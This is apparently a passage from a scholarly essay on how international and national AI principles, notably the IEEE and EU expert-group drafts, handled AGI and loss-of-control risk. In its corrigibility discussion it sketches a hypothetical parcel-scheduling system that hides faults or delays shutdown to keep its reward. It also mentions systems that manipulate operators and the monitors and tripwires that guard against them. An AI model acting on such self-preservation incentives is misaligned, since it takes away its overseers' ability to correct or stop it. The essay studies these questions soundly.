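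The OECD's original text has five principles. The first is that AI should benefit people and the planet, and the other four concern human values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. The text also recommends that governments invest in research, support the digital infrastructure that AI needs, create a policy environment that helps people adopt AI, prepare workers for change, and cooperate internationally.

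The safety principle requires AI systems to work properly throughout their lives and not to "pose unreasonable safety risk" in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, or in other adverse conditions. To achieve this, developers and operators should keep records of data, processes and decisions so that others can trace the cause of a result, and they should manage risk at every phase. For example, the makers of a self-driving car would keep enough information for an investigator to reconstruct a crash, and would reassess the danger whenever they changed the software.

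The OECD's online commentary on *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* explains that consumer protection law and similar rules already identify which safety risks are unreasonable. Governments then have to decide how far those rules apply to AI. This approach is sensible for cars and household appliances, because regulators have long experience of how such products fail. It gives regulators little help with a system that might escape human control, because no such product has a track record.

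The OECD's 2019 definition of AI also partly assumed human control. It described an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This would probably still have covered a system with a goal its makers had not intended, because they would have given it some objective, but the definition did not prompt anyone to ask whether the system was pursuing that objective. The preamble acknowledges that future applications "may be hard to foresee", then argues that people will adopt AI only if they find it trustworthy.

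A month later, at Osaka, the G20 leaders welcomed their version of the principles. This took the wording well beyond the OECD's members, since the G20 includes China, India and Russia, none of which had formally adhered to the OECD text by the end of 2023. The G20 version had the same omissions, so the governments with the most capable AI industries now shared a statement that required AI to be safe but did not mention AGI.

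### What the OECD added in 2023 and 2024

The Recommendation required the committee to review it within five years. Before the review, the committee sent governments a questionnaire that included questions about the main opportunities and risks of advanced AI models. In its report to ministers, the OECD (2024) concluded that the text remained fit for purpose overall but needed updating, partly because of AI that generates text and images.

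The OECD's governing body had already changed the definition in November 2023. The current version drops the words "human-defined" and describes an AI system as working towards "explicit or implicit objectives" and inferring from its input how to produce an output. The OECD made the change for technical accuracy, but the new wording also fits a system whose goals emerged during training without anyone choosing them. The OECD reports that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition in law or official guidance.

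The May 2024 revision affected safety more directly. The provisions on records and risk management moved to the accountability principle, and a new clause replaced them. Under this clause, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour. The 2019 text had mentioned only that somebody might decide to retire a system while it was in operation, and had not required that anyone be able to do so.

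The OECD's phrase "undesired behaviour" is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that insults customers and a system that resists its operators. The OECD clause is weaker than the Universal Guidelines of 2018, which require an institution to terminate a system it can no longer control. It requires the means to stop a system, where appropriate, but doesn't specify when anyone must use them.

The OECD's experience partly supports the transmission account. The OECD already had a text, a committee and a scheduled review, so when governments became interested in the control of AI, they had a place to put a clause about it. The questionnaire shows that officials had advanced models in mind. But the new clause came after the arrival of capable chatbots and the public warnings of 2023, and nothing in the 2019 principle on safety foreshadows it. There is little sign that concern about catastrophic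 risk persisted within the OECD between 2019 and 2023.

### National strategies

Few countries had a national AI strategy in 2017. By January 2024, 41 of the 46 governments that had adhered to the OECD's Recommendation had one. According to the OECD, most of these strategies focus on growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, research investment, and skills. The OECD doesn't list safety, but it gives these only as examples of what the strategies have in common.

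The table compares five early national texts with the British strategy of 2021. The House of Lords report was a parliamentary committee's advice to the government, while the others set out government policy.

| Document | Main aim | Ethics content | AGI or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, 2017 | Train and keep AI researchers, with centres in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto | Research on the economic, ethical, policy and legal implications of AI | Not among its four stated goals |
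| China, New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017 | Make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 | Ethical norms in stages, and codes of conduct for developers | AI should remain safe and controllable; risk assessment and early warning |
| France, AI for Humanity, 2018 | Attract talent, open up data and support French companies | Transparency about algorithms that the state uses; public debate on ethics | Not among its announced priorities |
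| Germany, Artificial Intelligence Strategy, 2018 | Make Germany and Europe leading locations for AI | Ethical and legal requirements built in from the design stage | Distinguishes "strong" from "weak" AI and limits the strategy to weak AI |
| House of Lords, *AI in the UK*, 2018 | Make Britain a leader in ethical AI | Five principles for a cross-sector code | Mostly about narrow AI; the code would deny AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people |
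| United Kingdom, National AI Strategy, 2021 | Make Britain a "global AI superpower" within ten years | Standards, assurance of AI systems, and guidance for the public sector | States that the government takes the long-term risk of non-aligned AGI seriously |

Ethics appears in all six documents, but usually as a condition of economic success. Ministers hoped that people would buy and use AI they trusted, an idea that also appears throughout the OECD text. Governments writing strategies for this purpose had little reason to discuss catastrophe.

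The German government defined strong AI as having intellectual abilities equal to or greater than a person's and weak AI as solving specific problems, then limited its strategy to weak AI. The Lords committee made a similar choice, saying that by AI it normally meant systems limited to particular tasks. Neither decision implies that general AI is impossible or harmless. The German strategy contained no instruction for officials to think about general AI and no argument against Bostrom.

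The Lords committee's fifth principle is that nobody should ever "vest" in AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. It is unusual for a red line because it includes deception. The word "vest" means that it doesn't cover an AI that acquired the power without anyone's permission. The Asilomar principle on systems "designed" to improve themselves has the same gap.

In its AI plan, China's State Council told officials to focus on employment in the near term and social ethics in the longer term, while keeping AI development safe and controllable. "Controllable" may refer to technical control, political control or security against foreign interference. The risk assessment and early warning required by the plan could serve all three purposes, so the requirement is weak evidence that Chinese officials feared losing control to AI itself.

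The British strategy of 2021 is the clearest exception. Besides its sentence on non-aligned AGI, it tasked the Office for AI with coordinating the assessment of long-term risks across government. It also promised work with the defence and security services and leading researchers on catastrophic risks. The strategy was published more than a year before ChatGPT, so the renewed public alarm of 2023 cannot explain these commitments.

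The exception shows how easily a keyword search can mislead. *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official documents from eleven countries, the European Union and several international bodies, and reported that none used the term AGI. The documents were mostly recent. Those for Britain included a plan and a bill from 2025, but the paper doesn't discuss the 2021 strategy. The finding suggests that many governments avoided the term even after 2023. It doesn't show that they avoided the subject, since a clause about overriding an AI system need not mention AGI.

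### UNESCO's Recommendation of 2021

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, had to satisfy many more member states than the OECD did. Those states commissioned a text on AI ethics in November 2019. A group of 24 experts drafted it in 2020 and consulted the public, and government representatives then negotiated the wording over several sessions in 2021. The General Conference adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence that November. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, so it had no vote.

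The Recommendation sets out four values, ten principles and eleven policy areas, including data, the environment, gender, culture, education and health. It is firmer than the OECD text in places, stating that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance and that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems.

One passage of the Recommendation does look to the long term, warning that AI could eventually challenge people's sense of their own experience and agency, with consequences for autonomy, worth and dignity. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's terms, this concern is long-term because the effects are distant, but it doesn't involve the advanced capabilities or extreme outcomes that worried Bostrom. Koundouri and colleagues found that words beginning with "ethic" made up 0.79 per cent of the Recommendation, against 0.14 per cent for "risk". In the EU AI Act, the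 figures were 0.02 per cent for "ethic" and 0.89 per cent for "risk".

The absence of AGI from the UNESCO text is notable because Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, served on UNESCO's expert group on AI ethics. The Beijing clause on superintelligence needed the agreement of a few Chinese institutions, while a similar clause at UNESCO would have needed the acceptance of nearly every government in the world. That might explain the omission even if Zeng argued for a clause, and it isn't clear from the finished text whether he did.

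### Dismissed, postponed or nobody's job

There are at least three possible reasons why most official texts don't mention catastrophic AI risk. Governments may have thought the risk was not real, they may have decided to deal with it later, or no official may have had the task of dealing with it. Koundouri and colleagues suggest that AGI is absent because legislators may consider existing laws adequate or think special laws will be necessary only once AGI exists. Waiting until then would be a poor plan if Bostrom was right that the time to control such a system is before anyone builds it.

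Outright dismissal is the explanation that fits the evidence least well. The White House came closest to it by writing that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact" on current policy, but the same officials wrote that prudence called for some attention to harmful superintelligence. Governments that had dismissed the risk would not have asked for milestones. Germany may have limited its strategy to weak AI because it dismissed the risk, but a ministry planning research grants for the next few years might make the same choice without having any view on superintelligence.

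American officials postponed the problem. They had heard the argument, thought the danger was distant, and proposed a way to find out if it came closer. A government that postpones a problem needs someone to decide when the time has come to address it. The council gave that job to a subcommittee but set no threshold that would require action. If the housecleaning robot had appeared, the subcommittee would have reported a milestone, but senior officials would not have had to act.

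The third explanation is the most plausible for the OECD, Canada and France. The OECD text came from a committee on the digital economy, whose members dealt with privacy, innovation and online commerce, and Canada's strategy was a programme for researchers. People could do this work well without reaching a conclusion about extinction. The explanation doesn't fit the United States, where the Departments of Defense and Energy and the intelligence agencies had seats on the subcommittee. It also doesn't explain why Britain gave the Office for AI responsibility for long-term risk in 2021. Somebody must already have cared about the risk to assign responsibility for it, so the lack of a responsible official may be partly a result of low concern.

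The American government set catastrophic risk aside in October 2016, before the boom in AI ethics principles. Only ten of the dated documents in Jobin and colleagues' collection are from 2016 or earlier. The boom therefore cannot have caused the decision, which weakens the displacement account, but it might have made the decision easier to maintain. The White House had argued that work on present risks was the best preparation for distant ones, and an official who accepted this could regard each new agreement on fairness or transparency as progress on both. None of these texts shows an official reasoning in that way about a particular set of principles.

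## What changed between drafts

Most organisations that published principles released only a finished text, so an outsider can't tell whether anyone raised catastrophic risk during the drafting and lost the argument. The IEEE, however, published drafts of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and 2017 before the First Edition in 2019. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group also published a draft of its ethics guidelines, in December 2018, before the final text in April 2019. Both groups drafted a passage on the dangers of AGI, and very little of either reached the final version. The displacement account predicts cuts like these, but how far they support it depends on who wanted them and why.

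### What the IEEE's first draft asked for

Seven of the 80 committee-written pages in the IEEE's December 2016 draft covered AGI and superintelligence. Malo Bourgon and Richard Mallah led the committee that wrote them. The chapter relies on Bostrom's book but is calmer, and it never uses the words "extinction" or "catastrophe". The committee wrote that future systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, and that nobody could take a good outcome for granted.

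Most of the chapter is technical advice. The committee reasoned that a small mistake in a system's goals or training becomes more dangerous as the system becomes more capable. It therefore asked research teams to put more effort into safety as capabilities grew, and gave them five aims:

- Study known safety problems, such as those in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.
- Make systems transparent enough for their operators to follow their reasoning.
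- Build closed environments in which to develop and test potentially unsafe systems.
- Make systems fail gracefully when they meet hostile or unfamiliar inputs, or suddenly become more capable.
- Make systems "corrigible", meaning that they let their operators shut them down or modify them, and help if the job is difficult.

The last aim is hard to achieve because a system can lose reward by being switched off. Suppose a company rewards a scheduling system for each parcel delivered, and the system expects to deliver 500 parcels by noon and 500 more by evening. If an operator switches it off at noon, it loses half of its expected reward. A simple system can't act on this, but one that understood its own situation would have a reason to hide faults from the operator or delay the shutdown, even though nobody had designed it to protect itself. Its designers would have to change its goal so that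 it gains nothing by staying on. The OECD's 2024 clause requires that people have the means to override or decommission a system. More than seven years earlier, the IEEE's committee had asked for systems that wouldn't resist when people used those means.

The committee also argued that safety would be difficult to add late, citing the programming language C as an example. C marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing the text's length at the start. This saved memory but left programs open to buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for data. Attackers were still exploiting that flaw decades later. The designers of C might have avoided it if they had considered security from the beginning, and the committee wanted AI teams to consider safety just as early. The committee also distinguished a system that is "safe by design"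 from one that would manipulate its operators if restrictions didn't prevent it. In its view, monitors, tripwires and closed environments should be only backups in case the design fails.

The main proposal for institutions was that organisations trying to build very capable systems should set up review boards of impartial experts, involve them from the start of a project, and decide in advance which events called for a special review. The committee's examples were a system that dramatically outperformed expectations, one that rapidly improved itself, and one that failed to be corrigible. Two months earlier, the White House had asked officials to watch for milestones without deciding what they would do on reaching one, so the IEEE committee's plan was more complete. The boards would still have been fairly weak, because the committee didn't propose letting them stop a project.

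Two of the remaining recommendations concerned what laboratories tell each other. The committee wanted researchers to share safety work freely and to be able to warn the wider research community without fear of retribution if their laboratory was neglecting safety. It found the case for publishing other results less clear, because powerful systems could have political as well as economic consequences.

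Finally, the committee encouraged developers to adopt what Bostrom calls the common good principle, under which they should build superintelligence only if it serves everyone and follows "widely shared ethical ideals". Asilomar's principle 23, from early 2017, uses the same four words. A sentence from Bostrom's book, which was behind much of the public alarm, had therefore entered two principles documents in quick succession. This is good evidence that wording could pass from the existential-risk literature into the boom, the first step the transmission account needs.

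### From one chapter in eight to none

The IEEE called the proposals in its 2016 draft candidate recommendations and invited comments until 6 March 2017. The second draft, at the end of 2017, kept a chapter on AGI and superintelligence, but the chapter was a smaller part of a larger document. Newman's *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems*, a set of slides from the IEEE's standards association, described an increase from eight sections to thirteen. The five new sections covered classical ethics, well-being, policy, computing that deals with emotions, and mixed reality, which blends virtual surroundings with physical ones.

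The First Edition, which the IEEE offered to governments and businesses as guidance, has eleven chapters, and none is about AGI. In the acknowledgements, the IEEE explained that "for timing reasons" it had not been able to include the work of the committees on autonomous weapons, on extended reality (the new name for mixed reality), and on AGI and superintelligence. It thanked Bourgon, Mallah and the others for their leadership and described the work as ongoing. Once the chapters had completed their review and the IEEE had accepted them, they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or another IEEE publication, but the IEEE didn't promise this or set a date. It is uncertain whether the AGI chapter ever came out.

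The First Edition kept some general language that could cover advanced AI. One of its eight principles is that creators should guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of systems in operation. It also recommends that governments and industry identify decisions that people should never delegate to AI, and adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. The executive summary warns about privacy, discrimination, lost skills, economic harm, infrastructure security and, finally, "possible negative long-term effects on societal well-being".

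The 2016 draft included pages on corrigibility that explained what human control would mean for a very capable system. The 2019 First Edition kept the general language about control but left out that explanation. An engineer who read only the First Edition would have had little reason to connect "effective human control" with a system that might resist being switched off.

### What "timing reasons" could mean

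The IEEE's explanation deserves to be taken seriously, mainly because the third missing chapter covered extended reality, which was neither frightening nor politically delicate. Someone removing embarrassing subjects would have had no need to cut it. The IEEE also openly named the missing chapters, which would be strange if it wanted readers to forget those subjects.

But a version of the AGI chapter had been public since December 2016, and its seven pages would have added little to an edition of nearly 300. The law chapter alone had grown from six pages to 71, so the initiative evidently had time to finish long chapters. The AGI chapter lacked approval. In 2016 the committees had been publishing proposals for discussion, while the First Edition claimed to distil the consensus of everyone involved, and the IEEE had to accept each chapter before publication. AGI and autonomous weapons were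 probably the two most disputed subjects in the draft, so their chapters may have been late because consensus took longer to reach. The stated reason would then be true but incomplete.

The weapons chapter shows how disagreement might have arisen inside the association. In 2016 the chapter's committee complained that professional bodies' codes of conduct often had "significant loopholes", because the codes held members to standards that they didn't apply to the things members built. The IEEE is a professional body with a code of conduct, so it had an obvious reason to be careful about endorsing that complaint. The AGI chapter asked almost nothing of the IEEE itself, so there was no apparent reason for similar caution.

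The best evidence for a motive to play down catastrophe comes from Newman's slides. According to the slides, the IEEE created the initiative "to move beyond both the fear and the uncritical admiration" surrounding autonomous technologies. It also wanted to show that aligning technology with ethical values would help innovation "while diminishing fear in the process". Discussions had begun in late 2015, less than a year after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Reducing fear in order to help innovation sounds a lot like the purpose the displacement account gives the principles.

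The slides are better evidence of the IEEE's hopes than of why a chapter was missing in 2019. It isn't clear from them which fear was meant, and it could have been of unemployment, surveillance or killer robots as easily as of superintelligence. Making the technology safer is also an honest way to reduce fear, and Bourgon and Mallah's committee was trying to do that. The same initiative gave AGI a chapter in both drafts, so its purpose did not stop it from discussing the subject in the two years after its launch.

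The standards that grew out of the initiative also left out AGI. The projects Newman listed in 2017 covered the design process, transparency, bias and several kinds of personal data. None was on corrigibility or review boards for advanced AI. But engineers can't easily standardise something they don't know how to build, and in 2017 nobody could have written a test for corrigibility in a superintelligence.

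### The European draft of December 2018

The European group, the High-Level Expert Group on AI, had 52 members and a tighter schedule. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December, with a final version due in March. The section on "critical concerns raised by AI" begins by saying that members had not agreed how far the areas listed raised concerns. It also says that the list might be shortened after the public consultation.

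The first four concerns are identifying people without their consent, AI systems that conceal that they are machines, the scoring of citizens, and lethal autonomous weapons. The fifth, "potential longer-term concerns", comes with a warning that it had proved "highly controversial" among the members. The group wrote that all current AI was limited to particular domains. It added that the probability of the long-term scenarios might be very low from the perspective of 2018, but the potential harm could in some instances be very high, so Europe should keep such risks under consideration and spend money on reducing uncertainty about them.

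Asilomar's principle 21 covers a similar combination of low probability and great harm, and requires effort in proportion to the expected impact. The European group asked for less, perhaps because it compared long-term risks with "black swans", events so rare that nobody can calculate their probability. Without a probability, nobody can calculate the expected impact either, and paying for research is reasonable in the meantime.

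The group gave three examples of long-term concerns and explained each in a footnote. One was AGI that improves itself without supervision by designing more powerful successors. The group wrote that such a system might lose its alignment with human values even if its designers had implemented them carefully, because nothing would guarantee that the values survived the process. A simple calculation shows why this might happen. If each generation had a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, the chance of their surviving 100 generations would be 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent.

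This differs from the main danger in the IEEE's chapter, which was that designers would specify a goal incorrectly at the start. Someone who followed Bostrom could also object to the European version on the grounds that a highly capable system would have a reason to copy its goals accurately, since a successor with different goals would be less likely to achieve the original ones. On that view, errors would be much rarer than one in a hundred, and the more serious problem would be a system determined to preserve goals that were wrong.

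The other two examples were artificial consciousness and artificial moral agents, meaning systems that reach their own normative judgements and act on them. The group feared that conscious AI might suffer on a large scale and might need rights. It noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan had declared that they aimed to build artificial consciousness. These concerns are separate from loss of control. A member could have thought self-improving AGI worth studying and machine suffering absurd, or the reverse, but the draft put both topics under one heading, which probably made the heading easier to oppose.

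The rest of the draft had no obvious place for such concerns. The group took its main principles from AI4People, a project whose authors included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the ethicist Virginia Dignum, Raja Chatila, who chaired the IEEE's initiative, and Francesca Rossi. That project had reviewed six earlier sets of principles, including Asilomar's and those in the IEEE's second draft. It had sorted their contents under four headings from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, explicability. The draft's discussion of avoiding harm covers privacy, discrimination, polarisation, vulnerable groups and the environment. Nothing recognisable remained of Asilomar's principles on superintelligence and existential risk after this process. Ordinary summarising had this effect, and it did not require anyone to be hostile to the subject.

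### What the final guidelines kept

The group presented its final text on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a comparison on the legal blog Inside Privacy, found that the final text kept many core elements of the draft in a more streamlined form. The group reduced the ten requirements for trustworthy AI to seven, mostly by merging them. For example, it combined robustness with safety, and human oversight with respect for human autonomy. The only real addition was societal and environmental well-being, under which AI should benefit future generations as well as people alive today.

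| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risks | A sub-section with AGI, consciousness and moral agents as examples, each explained in a note | The examples appear only in a footnote, which records that members disagreed |
| Objectionable uses | "Critical concerns", on which the group had not reached agreement | "Concerns" and "tensions", with no use of "red lines" or "non-negotiable" |
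| Requirements | Ten, in alphabetical order | Seven, mostly by merging |
| Commitment by companies | A promised mechanism for formally endorsing the guidelines | A trial of the assessment list |

*No red lines*, an article by Klöver and Fanta based on interviews with members of the group, reported that the section on long-term risks had "disappeared completely", apart from a hint in a footnote. According to the article's account of the footnote, some members thought strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could be examples "of such long-term risks", while many others considered this unrealistic. The word "such" implies that the text above the footnote still mentioned long-term risks in some form, so "disappeared completely" seems too strong. The group seems to have kept the general idea and removed the examples and the reasoning.

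That is still a large change. The December draft explained why self-improving AGI might be dangerous even if built with care, while the April version said that some experts worried about it and more did not. Disclosing this disagreement in a footnote was unusually honest, since most drafting committees conceal theirs. But the footnote gives a busy reader reason to ignore the subject.

The last row of the table concerns commitment. The draft had promised a way for organisations to voluntarily endorse and sign up to the guidelines. Reed Smith's *Why are the AI Ethics Guidelines important?* (2019) pointed out that the group replaced this with a pilot phase to test its assessment list, a set of questions for developers. Critics of ethics washing might see this as a retreat, but it could also have limited ethics washing, because companies couldn't advertise that they had signed the guidelines.

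### Metzinger's account of the red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, told Klöver and Fanta how the text had changed. He and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining red lines, the things nobody in Europe should do with AI. After several workshops, they produced a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise. According to Metzinger, the group's industry representatives then pressed to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document. He objected that the result contained no non-negotiable principles.

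Ursula Pachl, of the European consumer organisation BEUC, gave a similar account. She said that industry members had been keen to play down the risks of AI, above all Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who had made sure that "red lines" were removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment to Klöver and Fanta. Of the 52 members, 23 came from companies and three from lobbying associations, so industry made up half the group. By the article's count, the group had only four ethics experts and ten organisations for consumer protection and civil rights. Pachl thought SAP was in effect present three times, through its own expert, Digitaleurope, and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

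Metzinger's four restricted areas correspond to the first four items in the published draft, where they were already listed as "critical concerns" and the group already acknowledged that it disagreed about them. The demotion from prohibition to concern had therefore probably begun before anyone outside the group saw the text, so a comparison of the two published versions would not show it.

The draft was also inconsistent in its firmness. In the chapter on rights, the group wrote that citizens should never be subject to "systematic scoring by government", which was effectively a red line, though the group didn't call it one. Five pages later, it wrote that large-scale scoring endangers people's freedom especially when authorities do it disproportionately or without a legitimate purpose. On autonomous weapons, the group supported the European Parliament's call for a common legal position,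 then observed that such weapons could reduce collateral damage. Evidently, both members who wanted prohibitions and members who didn't had contributed to the text.

Metzinger and Pachl were on the losing side, so some exaggeration is to be expected. But they came from different kinds of organisation and described the same events, and Metzinger wasn't hostile to the outcome as a whole. He told Klöver and Fanta that the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject. Their evidence that companies weakened the language on prohibited uses is strong for a negotiation held behind closed doors, though an account from the industry side would make it stronger.

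### Who objected to the long-term section

Klöver and Fanta tell a different story about long-term risks. They report that two academics, Dignum and Floridi, threatened to withdraw from the group if the document kept the long-term concerns. They quote neither of them and don't identify who told them about the threats. They say that Floridi had recently been due to advise Google on its ethics board, but offer no evidence that this affected his view of AGI. Without Dignum's and Floridi's own accounts, the threats are plausible but rest on one article, and the reasons for them can only be inferred.

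If the report is correct, honest scientific doubt is the most natural explanation. According to the footnote, many members thought the scenarios unrealistic, and even Metzinger, who defended the section, conceded that they were very unlikely. Somebody who regarded superintelligence as science fiction could reasonably fear that a chapter on it would damage the credibility of the rest of the guidelines, including the parts on discrimination and surveillance. Crawford had made a related complaint in 2016, that such worries distracted people from real problems with AI.

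Companies had much less at stake in this section than in the red lines. A ban on face recognition would have cost some of them sales, whereas the long-term section asked Europe to keep an open mind and fund research, and some of that money might have gone to companies. An industry member might still have wanted the section removed, because frightening scenarios could encourage regulation, and Pachl's general remark about playing down risks would cover that. But if industry pressure had been the main cause, the article's account would be hard to explain, since its writers blamed industry freely elsewhere.

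Floridi and Dignum also had more influence than two votes out of 52 would imply. They had helped write the framework that gave the draft its main principles, and the guidelines would have lost authority if two of the group's best-known ethicists had walked out. Supporters of the long-term section would have done less damage by leaving. One of them may have been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who was in the group according to CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published*.

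### What the deadline did

The 16 weeks between the draft and the final text included the consultation and the group's work on more than 500 comments. The group missed its March deadline by about a week. AI researchers themselves disagreed about whether superintelligence was realistic, and nobody could have settled that question in the time available.

However, the deadline alone doesn't explain why the section was shortened instead of kept with its warning label. When members of a group like this one can't agree on a passage and have to publish, those who would be content without it can wait, while its supporters have to persuade the others. A short schedule therefore favours deletion, even if nobody wants to hurry for that reason. The same thing could have happened at the IEEE, which left out the chapters whose review was unfinished and went ahead with the rest.

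The European deadline also delayed the group's work on regulation, which supports part of the displacement account more directly than the cuts do. Half of the group's task was to recommend policy, including how Europe should regulate AI, and Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl were jointly responsible for drafting those proposals. Klöver and Fanta reported that the group had interrupted its discussion of laws in November 2018 because it feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had written in its draft that the guidelines were not a substitute for regulation and didn't aim to deter it. But work on the guidelines did displace work on regulation for some months, and Klöver and Fanta thought that the delay suited Digitaleurope's members well.

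Metzinger called this sort of thing ethics washing. His description fits Wagner's argument and adds a specific meeting schedule as evidence. But the laws under discussion concerned product safety, liability, data protection and whether people have a right to know that they are dealing with a machine. Nothing in the account suggests that the group postponed a proposal about AGI, so the delay is evidence that principles held back AI law in general, and only indirect evidence that they held back protection against catastrophe.

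### Why two cases can't settle the matter

Both cases contradict the separate-tracks account's prediction that drafters would seldom raise the subject. The IEEE's and the Commission's experts raised it and published several paragraphs or pages on it. Both cases also fit the displacement account's prediction that drafters would cut or soften the mention to reach agreement. The European footnote also fits the weakest form of the transmission account, since the mention survived in milder words.

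How strongly this supports displacement depends on how often committees cut contested passages anyway. Suppose drafters would cut nine in ten passages on AGI if displacement were common, and five in ten otherwise. Two independent cuts would then multiply the odds in favour of displacement by (0.9 ÷ 0.5)², or 3.24, taking a person from even odds to about 76 per cent. If drafters would cut eight in ten contested passages on any subject anyway, the multiplier would be only 1.27, and the same person would end at about 56 per cent. Committees also cut the red lines, which were contested but had nothing to do with AGI, and the IEEE's chapter on weapons. The second set of numbers may therefore well be closer to the truth.

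The two cases aren't independent, either. Dignum sat on both the IEEE initiative's executive committee and the European group, and the European draft took the IEEE's second draft into account. Both final texts came out in 2019. If opinion among AI ethicists had turned against talk of superintelligence by then, it would have affected both texts, making them closer to one case than two. Mallah was also on the IEEE committee, so overlapping membership could have protected the subject as well as threatened it. There is no evidence that Dignum or Mallah influenced the decision on the AGI chapter.

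The choice of cases is also a problem, because these two were selected for having a published draft with a passage on AGI that was later deleted. Texts that added or kept language on such risks are just as relevant. Zeng got a clause on superintelligence into the Beijing principles, the OECD added one on overriding AI systems, and a principle on existential risk survived the vote at Asilomar.

It is also unclear what to compare the final texts with. Both lost material that was in their drafts. But if neither committee had met, the Commission would not have circulated an account of misaligned AGI for comment across Europe, and engineers who might never have read Bostrom would not have received a chapter on corrigibility. The drafts may have had a larger effect on their readers than the deletions had, or neither may have had much effect.

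Better evidence probably exists in records that are harder to see. The experts at the OECD and UNESCO handed their texts to officials and negotiators, and companies wrote their principles internally. If minutes or early drafts from a dozen such bodies showed that people repeatedly proposed clauses on loss of control and others repeatedly removed them, that would support the displacement account much more strongly than the IEEE and European group cases do. If hardly anyone had proposed such a clause, those two committees would look like exceptions, and the separate-tracks account would explain most of the other cases.

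## Where existential-risk organisations took part

The minutes of most drafting committees are private, but several bodies published their members' names, and some outside organisations published the advice they gave. According to these records, people from existential-risk organisations took part in the IEEE's initiative, the European expert group, the Partnership on AI and a United Nations process on digital cooperation. Nobody on the OECD's expert group represented such an organisation, although most governments eventually used the text based on its work.

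Membership is weak evidence of influence. A member can attend every meeting without changing anything, and charities have a reason to describe their own work as successful. The evidence would be much stronger if an organisation had asked for something specific that the draft lacked, the final text had included it, and nobody else was a likelier source. Only the IEEE's chapter on AGI clearly meets this standard, and only in the drafts.

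| Body | Organisation or person | Role | Years | Documented result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE initiative, AGI committee | Malo Bourgon (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute) | Co-chairs | 2016–2019 | A chapter in both drafts, left out of the First Edition |
| IEEE initiative, other committees | People from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, among others | Members | 2016 | No clause that anyone has traced to them |
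| European expert group | Jaan Tallinn, co-founder of two existential-risk organisations | Member | From 2018 | Nothing recorded under his name |
| European consultation | Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Written advice | 2018–2019 | Two of its suggestions appear in the final text, perhaps for other reasons |
| Partnership on AI | Future of Humanity Institute | Partner | From May 2017 | No published result credited to it |
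| Partnership on AI | Future of Life Institute | Partner | From October 2017 | No published result credited to it |
| UN Roadmap for Digital Cooperation | Future of Life Institute | Co-champion for AI | 2020 | Joint proposal for an advisory body, which the UN formed in 2023 |

### The IEEE's committees

Three of the six members the IEEE listed for its AGI committee in December 2016 worked for existential-risk organisations. Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Mallah directed AI projects at the Future of Life Institute and also worked for the software company Cambridge Semantics. Carrick Flynn was a research assistant at the Future of Humanity Institute. The others were Roman Yampolskiy, who defended the Asilomar principle on capability caution; the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman; and Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley.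 Given this membership, the chapter's reliance on Bostrom is unsurprising.

People who worried about catastrophe also joined committees on other subjects. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Shahar Avin, both of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), sat on the sixteen-member committee on general principles. Its four main issues were human rights, accountability, transparency and the misuse of AI. Tallinn and Bourgon were on the committee that considered how to build a community's values into machines. Miles Brundage, who had complained in 2015 that people misdescribed Bostrom's ideas, was on the law committee.

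This fits poorly with the separate-tracks account, which predicts that such people would stay away or keep to themselves. But the general principles published that month list neither extinction nor loss of control among their main issues. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Avin may have raised those subjects and failed to get them included, or been content to leave them to the AGI committee. Avin also worked on misuse for its own sake, so the committee's fourth issue may have suited him.

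The IEEE was easy to join because it relied on volunteers. After the first draft, Bourgon moderated a workshop to revise one of its sections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *MIRI's July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). The IEEE published the First Edition in 2019 without the AGI chapter, but still listed Bourgon and Mallah as the AGI committee's chairs. Mallah was also one of fourteen ordinary members of the initiative's executive committee at the time.

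In 2016 Mallah had also chaired the committee on autonomous weapons, whose chapter the IEEE left out as well. The omissions are better evidence that even an experienced insider couldn't get a disputed chapter through the review in time than that the IEEE was rejecting people from existential-risk organisations. By 2019 Peter Asaro chaired the weapons committee instead, and the third missing chapter, on extended reality, came from a committee led by people from Cisco and the IEEE itself.

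### One seat and one submission in Brussels

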